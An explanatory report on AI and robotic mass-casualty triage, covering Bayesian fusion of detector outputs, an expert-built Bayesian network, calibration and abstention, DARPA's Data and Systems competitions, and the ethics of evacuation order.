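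### Bayesian fusion

Bayes' rule, which updated the search map earlier, can also take account of how often a detector is wrong. Suppose that 20% of casualties are bleeding severely. This starting probability is called the *prior*. A detector raises an alarm for 70% of these casualties and for 10% of everyone else. Among 100 casualties, that makes 14 correct alarms and 8 false ones:

P(severe bleeding, after an alarm) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08) = 0.64

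The other 78 casualties set off no alarm, but six of them are bleeding severely:

P(severe bleeding, after no alarm) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72) = 0.08

The result of one calculation can serve as the prior for the next. If the errors in two photographs are independent, the possible results are:

| What the robot has | Probability of severe bleeding |
|---|---|
| No usable photograph | 0.20 |
| One photograph, no alarm | 0.08 |
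| One photograph, alarm | 0.64 |
| Two photographs, no alarm in either | 0.03 |
| Two photographs, alarm in one | 0.37 |
| Two photographs, alarm in both | 0.92 |

The probability of bleeding stays at 0.20 if the robot couldn't see the casualty, but falls to 0.08 if it looked and found no bleeding. Software that records both cases as "no bleeding" loses this difference.

Because PRONTO needs only one "yes" to report bleeding, it would do so whether the probability was 0.37 or 0.92. Reporting it at 0.37 may well be sensible, since missing severe bleeding is worse than a false alarm, but a medic choosing between two such casualties would want to know which one was more likely to be bleeding.

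The figure of 0.92 is too high if the same thing caused both alarms. A red jacket looks red from every side, so a second alarm from the same detector may add almost nothing to the first. A thermal camera would be a better second source because it makes different mistakes.

### Team Chiron's Bayesian network

A Bayesian network does this calculation for many findings at once. Each finding is a node in a diagram, and an arrow runs from a cause, such as a head injury, to an effect, such as closed eyes. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes (its "parents"). The probability of a complete set of findings is the product of the matching entries:

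P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

To find the probability of a torso injury, for example, software adds up the probabilities of the sets that fit the robot's observations and include a torso injury, then divides that sum by the total probability of all the sets that fit the observations.

Rusiecki and colleagues built such a network for Carnegie Mellon's Team Chiron, covering the nine findings that teams report. The probabilities came from three experts, each with more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine. The engineers interviewed each expert about which signs matter and how they relate, then drafted the diagram and its tables. In later sessions, the experts looked for gaps and challenged the assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the numbers by hand.

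The engineers used a convention to convert the experts' statements into probabilities. They gave a strong link, such as "a lower extremity amputation almost always causes severe hemorrhage", a probability of 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate link, such as the one between a head injury and abnormal speech, 0.4 to 0.6. They kept a weak link close to the prior. The one exact value they give, a 0.7 probability of closed eyes after a head injury, is outside these ranges, so the convention left room for judgement. They don't report how closely the three experts agreed or how much slightly different numbers would change the results.

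The finished network is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and updates in less than a millisecond.

#### Detector errors

The network models uncertain links between findings but doesn't account for detector errors. Separate groups supplied the detectors as closed programs that gave a label and no measure of confidence. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) says the network treats each label as "hard evidence", meaning certainly true. The 2026 paper calls the labels uncertain evidence in one passage and direct evidence in another.

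A network that treats a detector's report as certain can give the wrong probability for an injury. Suppose severe bleeding is 90% likely if a leg is missing and 20% likely if not. When the amputation detector reports a missing leg, the network puts the probability of severe bleeding at 90%. If only half of such reports are correct, the probability should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

Rusiecki and colleagues also write that the network resolves contradictions, such as one program reporting an amputation and another reporting normal movement. But a network that treats both labels as certain can't correct either. It can only change its estimates for findings that no program reported. Giving each detector its own node, with its own error rates, would solve this. The team plans to add measures of confidence, which could let the network rely less on the colour camera in smoke, for example.

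#### How it fills in what no sensor saw

An observation can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows as well as along it. The team gives closed eyes a probability of 0.7 after a head injury. If we assume that 30% of casualties have a head injury and that 20% of the others have closed eyes, then seeing closed eyes raises the probability of a head injury from 0.30 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.60. A head injury is then more likely than not, even though no camera has seen a wound. If the robot makes no observations, the likelier answers are "no head injury" and "eyes open", which come entirely from the priors.

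### What the network added

The team compared the detectors' output with and without the network on 20 casualties in the Challenge's first round. Each casualty had nine fields to fill in, 180 in total:

| | Detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Wrong | 30 (17%) | 75 (42%) |
| Blank | 125 (69%) | 9 (5%) |
| Correct among those filled in | 46% | 56% |

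The nine remaining blanks belong to one casualty whom the robots never found. For the other 19, the network filled in every field.

Rusiecki and colleagues call the rise from 14% to 53% an increase in "overall triage accuracy". The figure is the share of all fields completed correctly, and they don't report how many casualties would have ended up in the right priority category. Most of the rise came from coverage, the share of fields completed at all, which went from 31% to 95%. The accuracy of completed fields rose by only about ten percentage points, and the number of wrong entries grew by a factor of two and a half.

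The answers the network inferred using general medical knowledge were probably more accurate than those the detectors got by observing the casualties. If the network left the detectors' 55 answers unchanged, it added 116 of its own and got 71 of them right (61%), compared with 46% for the detectors.

The network also raised the competition score from 25 to 61 out of 132 points in one run and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the other. No casualty's score fell. The detectors alone scored nothing on ten of the 20 casualties, and adding the network brought nine of those to between 3 and 7 points out of 12. However, a wrong answer scored the same as a blank, so filling in every field could raise the score but not lower it.

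#### Comparison with random guessing

Rusiecki and colleagues also compared the network with a program that picks at random from the permitted answers. The network did better on all nine findings. The guessing rates below follow from the number of permitted answers:

| Finding | Random guessing | With the network (19 casualties) |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing distress | 50% | 84% |
| Head injury | 50% | 79% |
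| Severe bleeding | 50% | 63% |
| Torso injury | 50% | 58% |
| Leg injury | 33% | 58% |
| Arm injury | 33% | 42% |
| Eyes | 33% | 42% |
| Movement | 25% | 42% |
| Speech | 25% | 37% |
| All nine | 39% | 56% |

Guessing on the 19 casualties the robots found would have filled in about 67 fields correctly, compared with the detectors' 25. More than half of the network's gain therefore came from giving an answer at all. The network was right about severe bleeding in 12 of the 19 casualties, and coin flips would do at least that well 18% of the time.

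Random guessing is also easy to beat. The network inferred all 19 of its answers on head injuries, and answering "normal" every time might have scored just as well. A tougher test, which the team hasn't published, would assign every casualty the answers the network produces before it receives any observations, then measure how much the robots' observations improve the score.

#### What a responder would read

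A responder who received these results would see nine completed fields for each casualty, about four of them wrong on average. Without the network, the responder would have seen about three completed fields and six blanks, and could have used the blanks to see what still needed checking.

An inferred "no torso injury" is the most dangerous entry because readers can mistake it for an examination result. The report should mark each field as observed or inferred, give its probability, and list the observations it is based on. The network already calculates the probabilities, and Rusiecki and colleagues identify showing uncertainty to operators as future work.

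### From probabilities to a category

Even with perfect probabilities, the choice of category depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency-department records with a penalty that is three times as large for undertriage as for overtriage and doubles when the answer is two levels off.

The same penalty can choose a colour. Suppose a casualty has a 30% chance of being red, 50% of being yellow and 20% of being green:

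| Tag | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Green | 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.3 |

Red is the best choice, although yellow is the most likely category. If both kinds of error cost the same, yellow would be best.

On the larger of their two datasets, Qiang and colleagues found that raising the penalty for undertriage from one to five times that for overtriage cut undertriage from 13.0% to 8.0% but increased overtriage from 12.6% to 18.5%. The right ratio depends on how scarce treatment is, so emergency doctors should set it, and they may need to change it during an incident. Fixed rules or a model trained on one ratio hide this choice inside the software.

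### Comparing the three approaches

| | Fixed rules | Network built by experts | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing observation | Needs a rule of its own, or "not seen" becomes "absent" | Relies on the prior and the other observations | Needs training on incomplete records |
| Probabilities | None | Depend on the experts' estimates | Developers can check and correct them with enough cases |
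| Explanation | The check that decided the category | The observations that changed the probability | Partial, for example a heat map |
| Data needed | Only for testing | Only for testing | Many labelled casualties |

Learned models can handle missing measurements if developers plan for them. CRS-Triage receives a list of missing measurements and gives less weight to incomplete records. It also compares what the vital signs and the patient's complaint each suggest. When researchers replaced a patient's complaint with one from a patient at a different urgency level, this comparison distinguished altered from unaltered records fairly well (0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

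But the larger dataset held 418,100 emergency-department visits, while PRONTO's team had about 500 casualties, all role-players or manikins. With so little data, extra inputs can make a model less accurate. In tests of ATRACT, the British battlefield system, a model using heart rate, breathing rate and posture chose the right action 71.4% of the time, and adding movement lowered this to 57.1%. The two results may differ by only one video clip, so this is weak evidence that the extra input did harm.

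With a rule-based system, a medic can see that a casualty is red because of the breathing check, and can repeat that check. For ATRACT's network, Ahmad and colleagues used heat maps to show which parts of the picture influenced the result. For head injuries, the main influence was the hand the cadet held to their head, a gesture an unconscious soldier wouldn't make. For arm injuries, part of the background also influenced the result. An accuracy figure would have hidden these two weaknesses, but a medic in the field couldn't use the maps to check a category.

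For now, a network built by experts seems the best fit for robotic triage, as long as it includes the detectors' error rates. It can handle missing observations, and developers can build it without data from thousands of real casualties. Simple rules should still override it in a few cases, for example to stop software from declaring anyone dead.

### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often its predictions are true. For example, about 70% of the casualties it gives a 70% chance of severe bleeding should be bleeding severely. An accurate system can still be badly calibrated, for instance if it is right 80% of the time but reports 99% confidence.

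The confidence CRS-Triage assigned to its predictions differed from its accuracy by about two percentage points on average. Rusiecki, Hughes, Ahmad and their colleagues did not publish this figure for their systems, and their tests were too small to give a useful one. If a system is 80% confident in its prediction for each of ten casualties, anything from six to ten correct predictions would be unsurprising.

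Calibration can also fail when the type of incident changes. The detector from the bleeding example gives very different results as the prior changes:

| Share of casualties bleeding severely | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.25 |

At a bombing, a network with a prior of 20% would estimate an 8% chance of severe bleeding for a casualty without an alarm, when the true figure might be 25%. An incident commander could correct the prior by telling the system what has happened, and medics' first examinations could refine it.

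New settings cause similar problems even in much easier tasks. The skin-lesion software in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* gives a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one 90% of the time. It did so on images from its original sources, but only 84% of the time on another collection. Moving from make-up wounds to real ones is probably a bigger change than moving between image collections.

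### When to answer "unknown"

A system should report "unknown" when a second look would help more than a guess, which depends on how serious each mistake is. Suppose a false alarm for severe bleeding has a loss of 1, a missed case has a loss of 9, and a second look that settles the question has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of bleeding is p, reporting bleeding has an expected loss of 1 − p, and reporting none has an expected loss of 9p. A second look is therefore best when p is between 0.06 and 0.50. The robot should report bleeding after one alarm (0.64) but look again if it had no usable photograph (0.20) or if only one of two photographs set off an alarm (0.37). It should also look again after a single photograph without an alarm, because the probability (0.08) is still slightly above the lower limit.

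If medics and robots are busier and a second look carries a penalty of 0.8, the range for reporting "unknown" shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.20. At a penalty of 0.9 or more, the range disappears, and the system should report bleeding whenever its probability is above 0.10. "Unknown" is therefore most useful early on, while a robot is still beside the casualty and can move to get another view.

A triage system can reduce errors by declining to classify the cases it is least confident about. CRS-Triage undertriaged 9.6% of patients when it classified everyone in the larger dataset. Limiting it to the 80% of cases it was most confident about lowered the rate among those cases to 4.7%. The remaining cases go to a person, who may not be available in a mass-casualty incident. Referring 20% of 30 casualties would give medics six more people to examine.

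When CRS-Triage classified every case, it undertriaged about ten of every 100 patients. Fewer than four of these were among the 80 patients it was confident about. The remaining six, who shouldn't go to the back of the queue, were among the 20 it would otherwise have declined to classify, so it would have given nearly 30% of that group too low a priority.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar pattern in images from inside the digestive tract. When the software classified only the quarter of cases with the most confident predictions, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, mainly because it handled normal images well. It left most of the abnormal images unclassified and detected only 61% of the abnormalities in those it did classify.

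The same is likely at a disaster, since the people a robot can't assess are often face down, trapped or covered in dust. A casualty with no readings should therefore rank above one the robot has examined and found stable. The violet category already works somewhat like this, because it marks a casualty as awaiting examination rather than dead, but Álvarez-García and colleagues don't say where violet casualties should rank.

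A single "unknown" label is too vague to act on. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) separates cases that software can release, cases it flags for urgent review and cases it leaves for standard review, because the last two make different demands on staff. For a robot, the reason for the uncertainty also matters. If the casualty's back was out of view, the robot can drive around to see it. If two sensors disagree, a third might resolve the conflict. If the radar has failed, another robot should go to the casualty.

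Sometimes a casualty is unlike anything in the training data. The hospital program in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) makes no prediction when a patient's record is too unfamiliar. A similar test would suit injury detectors, but detectors trained only on wounds simulated with make-up might make no prediction for most casualties at their first real incident. Medics would then have to examine nearly everyone themselves, though they would at least know that the robots' injury reports were unreliable.

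## Deciding who is treated and evacuated first

START and SALT don't rank people within a priority category, so if eight casualties are tagged red and the only ambulance has room for one, someone has to choose among them.

### Severity and benefit

One option is to take the most severely injured casualty. Another is to take the casualty whom evacuation would help most. Suppose casualty A has a 0.2 chance of surviving without evacuation and a 0.3 chance with it, while evacuation would raise casualty B's chance from 0.5 to 0.9:

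| Who gets the place | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A is in greater danger, but evacuating B saves more lives on average. SALT's expectant category roughly follows the same idea by delaying care for people who are unlikely to survive with the help available.

If a second ambulance is on its way, the order of evacuation should depend on how much each casualty would lose by waiting for it. Suppose it will arrive in 30 minutes, and waiting would lower A's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.2 and B's from 0.9 to 0.85. Sending A first gives 0.3 + 0.85 = 1.15 expected survivors, and sending B first gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. In this case, A should go first, although B still gains four times as much from immediate evacuation as A does. Software that ranks by benefit therefore needs the next vehicle's arrival time.

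### Predicting life-saving interventions

Ranking casualties by how much they would benefit from evacuation requires two forecasts for each person, one with evacuation and one without. Hospital records show only one of the two outcomes, because each patient either went to hospital quickly or didn't. Simple comparisons between patients can also mislead. Crews rush the worst injured to hospital, so a model could learn to associate fast evacuation with death.

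Developers usually predict whether the patient later received a life-saving intervention, which the records do contain. To train a model, software picks many points in time in each patient's record. At each point, it pairs everything known so far, such as pulse, blood pressure and injuries, with a label for each intervention, which is 1 if the patient received it later and 0 if not. For example, if doctors put a breathing tube into a patient 40 minutes after arrival, the label for that intervention is 1 at 20 minutes. The model learns which patterns tend to come before each intervention and gives a new patient a score between 0 and 1.

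These labels record what doctors did, which isn't always what the patient needed. Some patients receive blood they don't need, and others die before anyone recognises that they are bleeding. A model can also learn to predict what doctors will do without assessing the patient's condition. Doctors usually give a sedative shortly before inserting a breathing tube, so a model can predict the tube from the sedative in the record, without using any information about the patient's breathing. Requiring predictions well in advance makes such clues less useful.

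Language models offer another approach. The University at Buffalo's *Trauma triage study tests AI to boost EMS accuracy* (2026) reports that surgeons tested a language model on 133 paediatric trauma calls. The model matched the staff's triage accuracy and helped clinicians correct misjudgements.

### The Data competition

The largest public test of intervention prediction was the Data competition, which DARPA ran alongside the robot contest in its Triage Challenge. It covered a later stage of a rescue, when medics have treated the most urgent casualties and put sensors on the rest, so the competing programs received much better measurements than a drone can make.

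The data came from real trauma patients at two hospital systems, in Maryland and Pittsburgh. Teams had trained on more than 6,000 cases by the end of the second year, according to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*. DARPA's *Data Competition* says each case in the first year could include over 500 variables, recorded from the ambulance or helicopter until four hours after admission. These variables included heart traces, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, laboratory results and treatments. The second year added ventilator data, pupil measurements and portable blood tests. DARPA left most of the gaps and faulty values in the data and tested the programs on patients whose records it had withheld from the teams.

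The rules changed each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of interventions | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Minimum warning | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
| Scoring | Points for beating other teams | Closeness to the right answer | Three separate tasks |
| Bar for a prize | Top five overall | Beat DARPA's baseline program and reach 0.65 on two interventions | Over 75% of the baseline program's score |

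The 2026 list had no group for bleeding control. In 2025, that group covered tourniquets and pelvic binders, which are among the most urgent treatments at a disaster.

#### 2024: points for beating other teams

DARPA (2024) used the Jaccard index to compare the interventions a program predicted in time with those the patient received. The index is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of different interventions on either list. If a patient received a breathing tube and blood, and the program predicted blood and a chest drain, the index is 1/3. Programs couldn't withdraw predictions.

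For each patient, the top three teams each got a point, with earlier warnings breaking ties. If a patient received no intervention, every team that predicted none got a point. Coordinated Robotics won with 625 points, but that total counts how often it placed in the top three or correctly predicted no intervention, so it doesn't measure how accurate the program was.

#### 2025: a score that rewarded overconfidence

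DARPA (2025) switched to an absolute score. A program that gave an intervention the score p earned p² if the intervention followed and (1 − p)² if it didn't. DARPA weighted the rare cases where an intervention followed to count as much in total as the common cases where it didn't.

A program that always answers 0 gets full marks for one half and nothing for the other, so it scores 50 out of 100. Two teams, AID3D and Deep Breathe, scored 50.00, which suggests their programs gave every patient the same answer.

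The formula also rewards overconfidence. If both outcomes carry equal weight and the evidence supports a 70% chance that a patient will need blood, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.37 on average (0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09), while a prediction of 1 scores 0.70. A team could therefore raise its score by rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1. AUSTERE's score of 34.2, the lowest that year, could reflect cautious probabilities as much as bad predictions.

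To win a prize, a team also needed an average of *sensitivity* and *specificity* above 0.65 for both airway treatment and bleeding control. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of patients not needing an intervention whom the program leaves unflagged. Guessing gives an average of 0.5. DARPA scored the programs generously, setting each one's alarm threshold at whatever level gave the best result on the test data.

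Even a program that passed might be of little use. DARPA's weights imply that bleeding control followed only about 1% of the data segments from the Maryland hospital. In every 10,000 segments, a program with sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 would correctly flag 65 of the 100 that preceded bleeding control and wrongly flag 3,465 others. About one alarm in 54 would be right. The share of correct alarms would be higher after a bombing, but the 0.65 standard is still low.

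DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* gives separate results for runs with less and less information. The table converts the leading teams' results to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Team | Full records | Basic records | Vital signs and earlier interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAI | 77.6 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 79.2 | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| AI-TEMPO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 71.6 |

The top program's score fell by only one point without the patient records. This is the competition's most encouraging result for disaster use, since rescuers at a collapsed building don't have casualties' laboratory results. But the last run still included interventions the patient had already received, which reflect a medic's judgment of the patient's condition. If MSAI's program answered only 0 or 1, its overall score of 77.4 means its sensitivity and specificity averaged about 77% across the interventions.

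#### 2026: three tasks

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) set three tasks:

- **First Look** (40% of the score). The program sees up to five minutes of data from before the patient reaches hospital and predicts which interventions will follow, and in which 15-minute period, up to four hours after admission. One run leaves out the vital signs and provides a short casualty report like the one robots produce.
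- **Continuous Alert** (40%). Hospital data arrives in 30-second pieces, and the program predicts interventions in the next 15 minutes, or the next hour for blood.
- **Resource Allocation** (20%). The program divides beds, surgery, blood, ventilators and evacuation places among the casualties of a simulated incident.

Half of the First Look score comes from *average precision*, which measures how well the program ranks patients. Suppose two of four patients receive blood and the program ranks them first and third. The top-ranked patient received blood (1/1), as did two of the top three (2/3), and average precision is the mean of these fractions, 0.83. DARPA then subtracts the share of patients who received blood, which is roughly what a random ranking would score, and rescales the result, which gives (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67. The other half of the score measures timing. A program earns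 1 if it gives the right period its highest score, 1/2 if it gives that period its second-highest score, and so on, with a deduction for what it could have earned by always guessing the earliest period.

Unlike the 2025 formula, average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so exaggerating them doesn't improve the result, but it also doesn't test calibration. Because Continuous Alert requires no minimum warning, a program could again earn points by detecting that doctors had begun preparing for a procedure.

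#### Results

| Place | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinated Robotics (625) | MSAI (77.4) | Disruptors |
| 2 | MSAI (555) | Coordinated Robotics (75.9) | OCA-SENTINEL |
| 3 | CAMA (532) | AI-TEMPO (72.6) | – |
| 4 | LENS (310) | CRITIC (66.2) | – |
| 5 | AI-TEMPO (268) | LENS (60.2) | – |

The first two columns come from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. Only self-funded teams could win money in the first two years, so the $300,000 first prize in 2025 went to Coordinated Robotics. CRITIC, a team from the research company Battelle, received an extra award for predicting airway and breathing interventions.

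In the final, Disruptors won $1 million and OCA-SENTINEL won $300,000. Neither name appears in the earlier rankings. DARPA lists the teams and prizes but no scores or methods, so it's unclear whether they beat the baseline program or only cleared the 75% bar. It's also unclear whether they won by predicting interventions or allocating resources well.

Results from two American trauma centres may not carry over to a battlefield or an earthquake, where injuries and treatment differ. Comparable military data would be hard to collect, because 75% of combat care given before patients reach hospital goes unrecorded, according to DARPA. The agency has started another contest, with $1 million in prizes, for software that documents this care and recommends treatment.

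### Dividing scarce resources

Resource Allocation comes closest to the decision an incident commander faces. Each scenario has 50 to 250 casualties from a shooting or a building collapse, and the available resources fall within one of three ranges:

| Resource | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 90–120 | 40–60 | 8–15 |
| Surgery places | 10–15 | 5–10 | 0 |
| Units of blood | 80–200 | 40–100 | 0–5 |
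| Ventilators | 25–50 | 10–20 | 0–5 |
| Evacuation places | 15–30 | 5–10 | 0–5 |

To save a patient, the program must assign everything the patient's real treatment required, such as a bed and a surgery slot for someone who had an operation. An evacuated patient gets everything they need at a better-equipped hospital and uses no local resources. The score is the number of patients saved divided by the number that a perfect allocation would have saved.

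The best person to evacuate is often the one whom the local hospital can't treat. Suppose there is one evacuation place, and the local hospital has one bed and no surgery. Casualty C needs an operation, while D needs only a bed and a chest drain. Evacuating C and treating D locally saves both, whereas evacuating D leaves C to die without an operation. This holds even if D is in greater danger at the time, as long as the local hospital can treat D soon enough. A list sorted by severity can't represent this because it leaves out what the local hospital can treat.

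The simulation is highly simplified. The resources patients receive determine whether they survive, with no element of chance, so it could not include casualties A and B, whose chances of survival differ. Patients do not get worse while waiting, and the program allocates all resources at once.

DARPA also counts every patient who died in hospital as impossible to save, because it assumes that care in a disaster would be no better than the care they received. This is reasonable for most fatal injuries, but some patients died because treatment started too late. Better triage could help these patients most, yet a program gets no credit for prioritising them. A program trained on the same labels will learn to pass over people who resemble these patients.

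### Updating the order

The best order can change within minutes. If the local hospital opens an operating theatre, casualty C can stay and someone else can have the evacuation place. Treatment also changes the order, so in the robot contest's 2026 final, DARPA judged evacuation priorities by each casualty's condition after initial assessment and treatment. These priorities counted for 15% of the score, and choosing the right people for the first vehicles counted for another 15%.

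Software can recalculate the ranking whenever a new reading, treatment or vehicle arrives, but frequent updates produce more false alarms. A program that checks each of 20 waiting casualties every five minutes, and wrongly reports that someone is getting worse in 5% of checks, would give medics 12 false alarms an hour (20 × 12 × 0.05). If each alarm moved a casualty to the top of the ranking, medics would spend much of their time walking between casualties.

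The order of evacuation doesn't have to be final until a vehicle is ready to load. Until then, software could wait for a second reading before changing anyone's place in it, except when a sign such as sudden heavy bleeding leaves no time. The software should also account for how long each person has waited, because a steady flow of slightly more urgent casualties could otherwise keep someone in the queue for hours.

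#### RoboScout's evacuation order

RoboScout won the grand prize in DARPA's robot contest, awarded for the most lives saved when robots worked with medics, so it must have produced a useful evacuation order. Its "inference engine" weighs observations from the drones and robot dogs to assess each person's injuries, according to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*. One of the team's leaders, Sarah Murthi, is a trauma surgeon at Baltimore's Shock Trauma Center (University of Maryland, *RoboScout DTC*), so the team could draw on experience of real trauma cases.

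Neither account explains how the system uses injuries to decide the evacuation order. It may rank casualties by severity, predicted treatment or expected benefit, and these methods would order casualties like A and B differently. If RoboScout trained an evacuation model on hospital records, the model would have the same problem as those in the Data competition, because the records show who received treatment rather than who needed it. The team could clear this up by publishing the system's inputs and the evacuation order it produces for a few test incidents.

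### Whose life comes first

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle the order, because people disagree about what triage should achieve. Suppose that casualty A is 20 and would live another 60 years after surviving, while B is 80 and would live another eight. With one place and no second ambulance, common principles lead to different choices:

| Principle | Choice | Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
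| Save the most lives | B | Adds 0.4 expected survivors, against 0.1 for A | Passes over people who are hard to save |
| Help the worst-off first | A | Has the lower chance without help | Can spend the last place on a tiny gain |
| Save the most years of life | A | Adds 6 expected years (0.1 × 60), against 3.2 for B (0.4 × 8) | Counts an old person's life for less |
| Give everyone an equal chance | Draw lots | Treats both claims as equal | Ignores how much more evacuation helps B |

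Mass-casualty triage usually aims to save the most lives, and DARPA built that aim into the Resource Allocation score. Every savable patient counts equally, and the worst-off get no extra weight. Age doesn't affect the score and isn't among the task's inputs. Saving the most lives this way seems a sensible default, but the choice should be explicit, because a commander who sees only a ranked list can't tell which principle produced it.

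War adds the question of whether medics may treat their own side first. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an enemy soldier who is bleeding to death should be treated before a friendly one with a broken arm. A similar question comes up after a shooting, when the wounded may include the attacker.

### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme took a different approach to these disagreements by trying to build software that decides as a particular trusted person would, instead of fixing one set of values. DARPA started the programme for situations with no agreed right answer, where developers can't test software by counting correct decisions (DARPA, 2022). Some companies measured how people decide, others built the software, and CACI, a defence contractor, ran the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

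McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four traits:

- *Merit focus*: how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus*: how far someone favours patients from their own unit.
- *Personal safety*: how much weight someone gives to their own safety during triage.
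- *Search or stay*: whether someone prefers to look for more casualties or to keep treating those already found.

The researchers recruited 75 US military participants, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants answered triage dilemmas that measured the four traits. They then saw decisions by an untuned baseline and by AI systems tuned to people with similar or very different traits, and rated how much they trusted each one.

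Tuned systems matched their human targets better than the baseline did on all four traits. Participants also trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (0.22 for single traits and 0.23 for combinations), so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to hand decisions to either the matching system or the baseline, they chose the matching one 85% of the time. Because the choice was forced, this doesn't show that they would let either system decide in a real emergency.

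In a virtual-reality exercise, the measured traits also predicted whom participants treated and evacuated first, though McVay and colleagues don't give the size of these effects. Their team included staff from CACI and from two of the companies that developed the technology, so an independent replication would be valuable. One of the developers, Kitware, has released its decision software as open source, which should make replication easier.

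Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, these also covered patients' likely quality of life and life expectancy. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This kept their opinions of AI from influencing their answers, but they might have trusted the same decisions less if they had known that software, not a colleague, made them. Dstl hasn't yet published results.

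#### Objections

A medic's trust in software doesn't make its decisions right. A medic who favours their own unit may trust software that does the same, but the software would break the Geneva rule more consistently than the medic. Designers could allow tuning of the choice between continuing to search and staying with a casualty, where reasonable medics differ, but block tuning that gives priority based on affiliation.

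Tuning systems to individual medics also makes treatment depend on luck. If two medics at the same bombing use systems with different settings, identical casualties could get different priorities. Medics already differ in this way without software, but a machine could apply one person's preferences to hundreds of casualties. An ambulance service or army could avoid this inconsistency by choosing one setting openly and in advance, though it would give up In the Moment's aim of matching systems to individual medics.

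The casualties have no say in either case. McVay and colleagues suggest using the method to bring patients' priorities into medical decisions. In a mass-casualty incident, this would work only for people who had recorded their wishes beforehand, and each person's wishes could affect only their own treatment, not their place in the queue.

DARPA originally planned to study small military units first and mass-casualty events in the second phase. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the second phase instead extended the work to cybersecurity. The published experiments therefore show that software can imitate a medic's priorities in predefined dilemmas, but they do not show whether using it at a large incident would save more people.

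## What the DARPA Triage Challenge measured and found

The Systems competition in the DARPA Triage Challenge tested whole systems, whereas most of the accuracy figures so far describe a single sensor or program tested on its own. Drones and ground robots had to find casualties at a staged disaster, assess them and send reports to a scoring computer, usually within half an hour. DARPA held three events, and in the last one the main prize depended on how well medics and machines worked together.

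### The three events

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Guardian Centers, Georgia | Guardian Centers, Georgia | Disaster City, Texas |
| Scenarios | Three courses, military and civilian | Plane crash by day, convoy ambush at night | Four tests of single skills, then incidents with medics by day and night |
| Who steered the machines | Operators or software | Software only | Either, with rewards for using software |
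| Cost of a wrong answer | Same as a blank | Lost points in most fields | Depended on the test |

The casualties were role-players and manikins with make-up wounds. In the 2025 event, some lay in smoke or darkness, under shallow rubble, or with their limbs across someone else's, while loudspeakers played gunshots and explosions. Some casualties' condition changed during the run, and a robot earned extra points if it went back and detected the change.

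DARPA published full scores for the first two events. The table shows the top six teams in 2025. The points system changed between the years, so the 2024 column can't be compared with the others.

| Team | 2024 | 2025, plane crash | 2025, night ambush | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
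| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 62.0 | 176 | 181 | 357 |

Battelle (2025) developed DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage), which won both years but received no prize money because DARPA was already funding it. The prizes went to the best self-funded teams, Coordinated Robotics ($120,000 the first year and $300,000 the second) and UAS-DTU ($60,000 and $150,000).

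Team rankings depended heavily on the scenario. DART won the daylight crash by 153 points but came fourth at night. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, RoboScout placed second overall in 2025, although it received the "No One Left Behind" award for finding the most casualties.

Reliability was also a problem, at least at the start. In 2024, 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. The team Engineering Dynamics scored 62 in its second run, one point more than DART, and zero in its other two. DARPA's tables don't show whether the zeros came from broken robots, lost radio links or bad reports, but in each case a responder would have got no help.

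### Penalties and guessing

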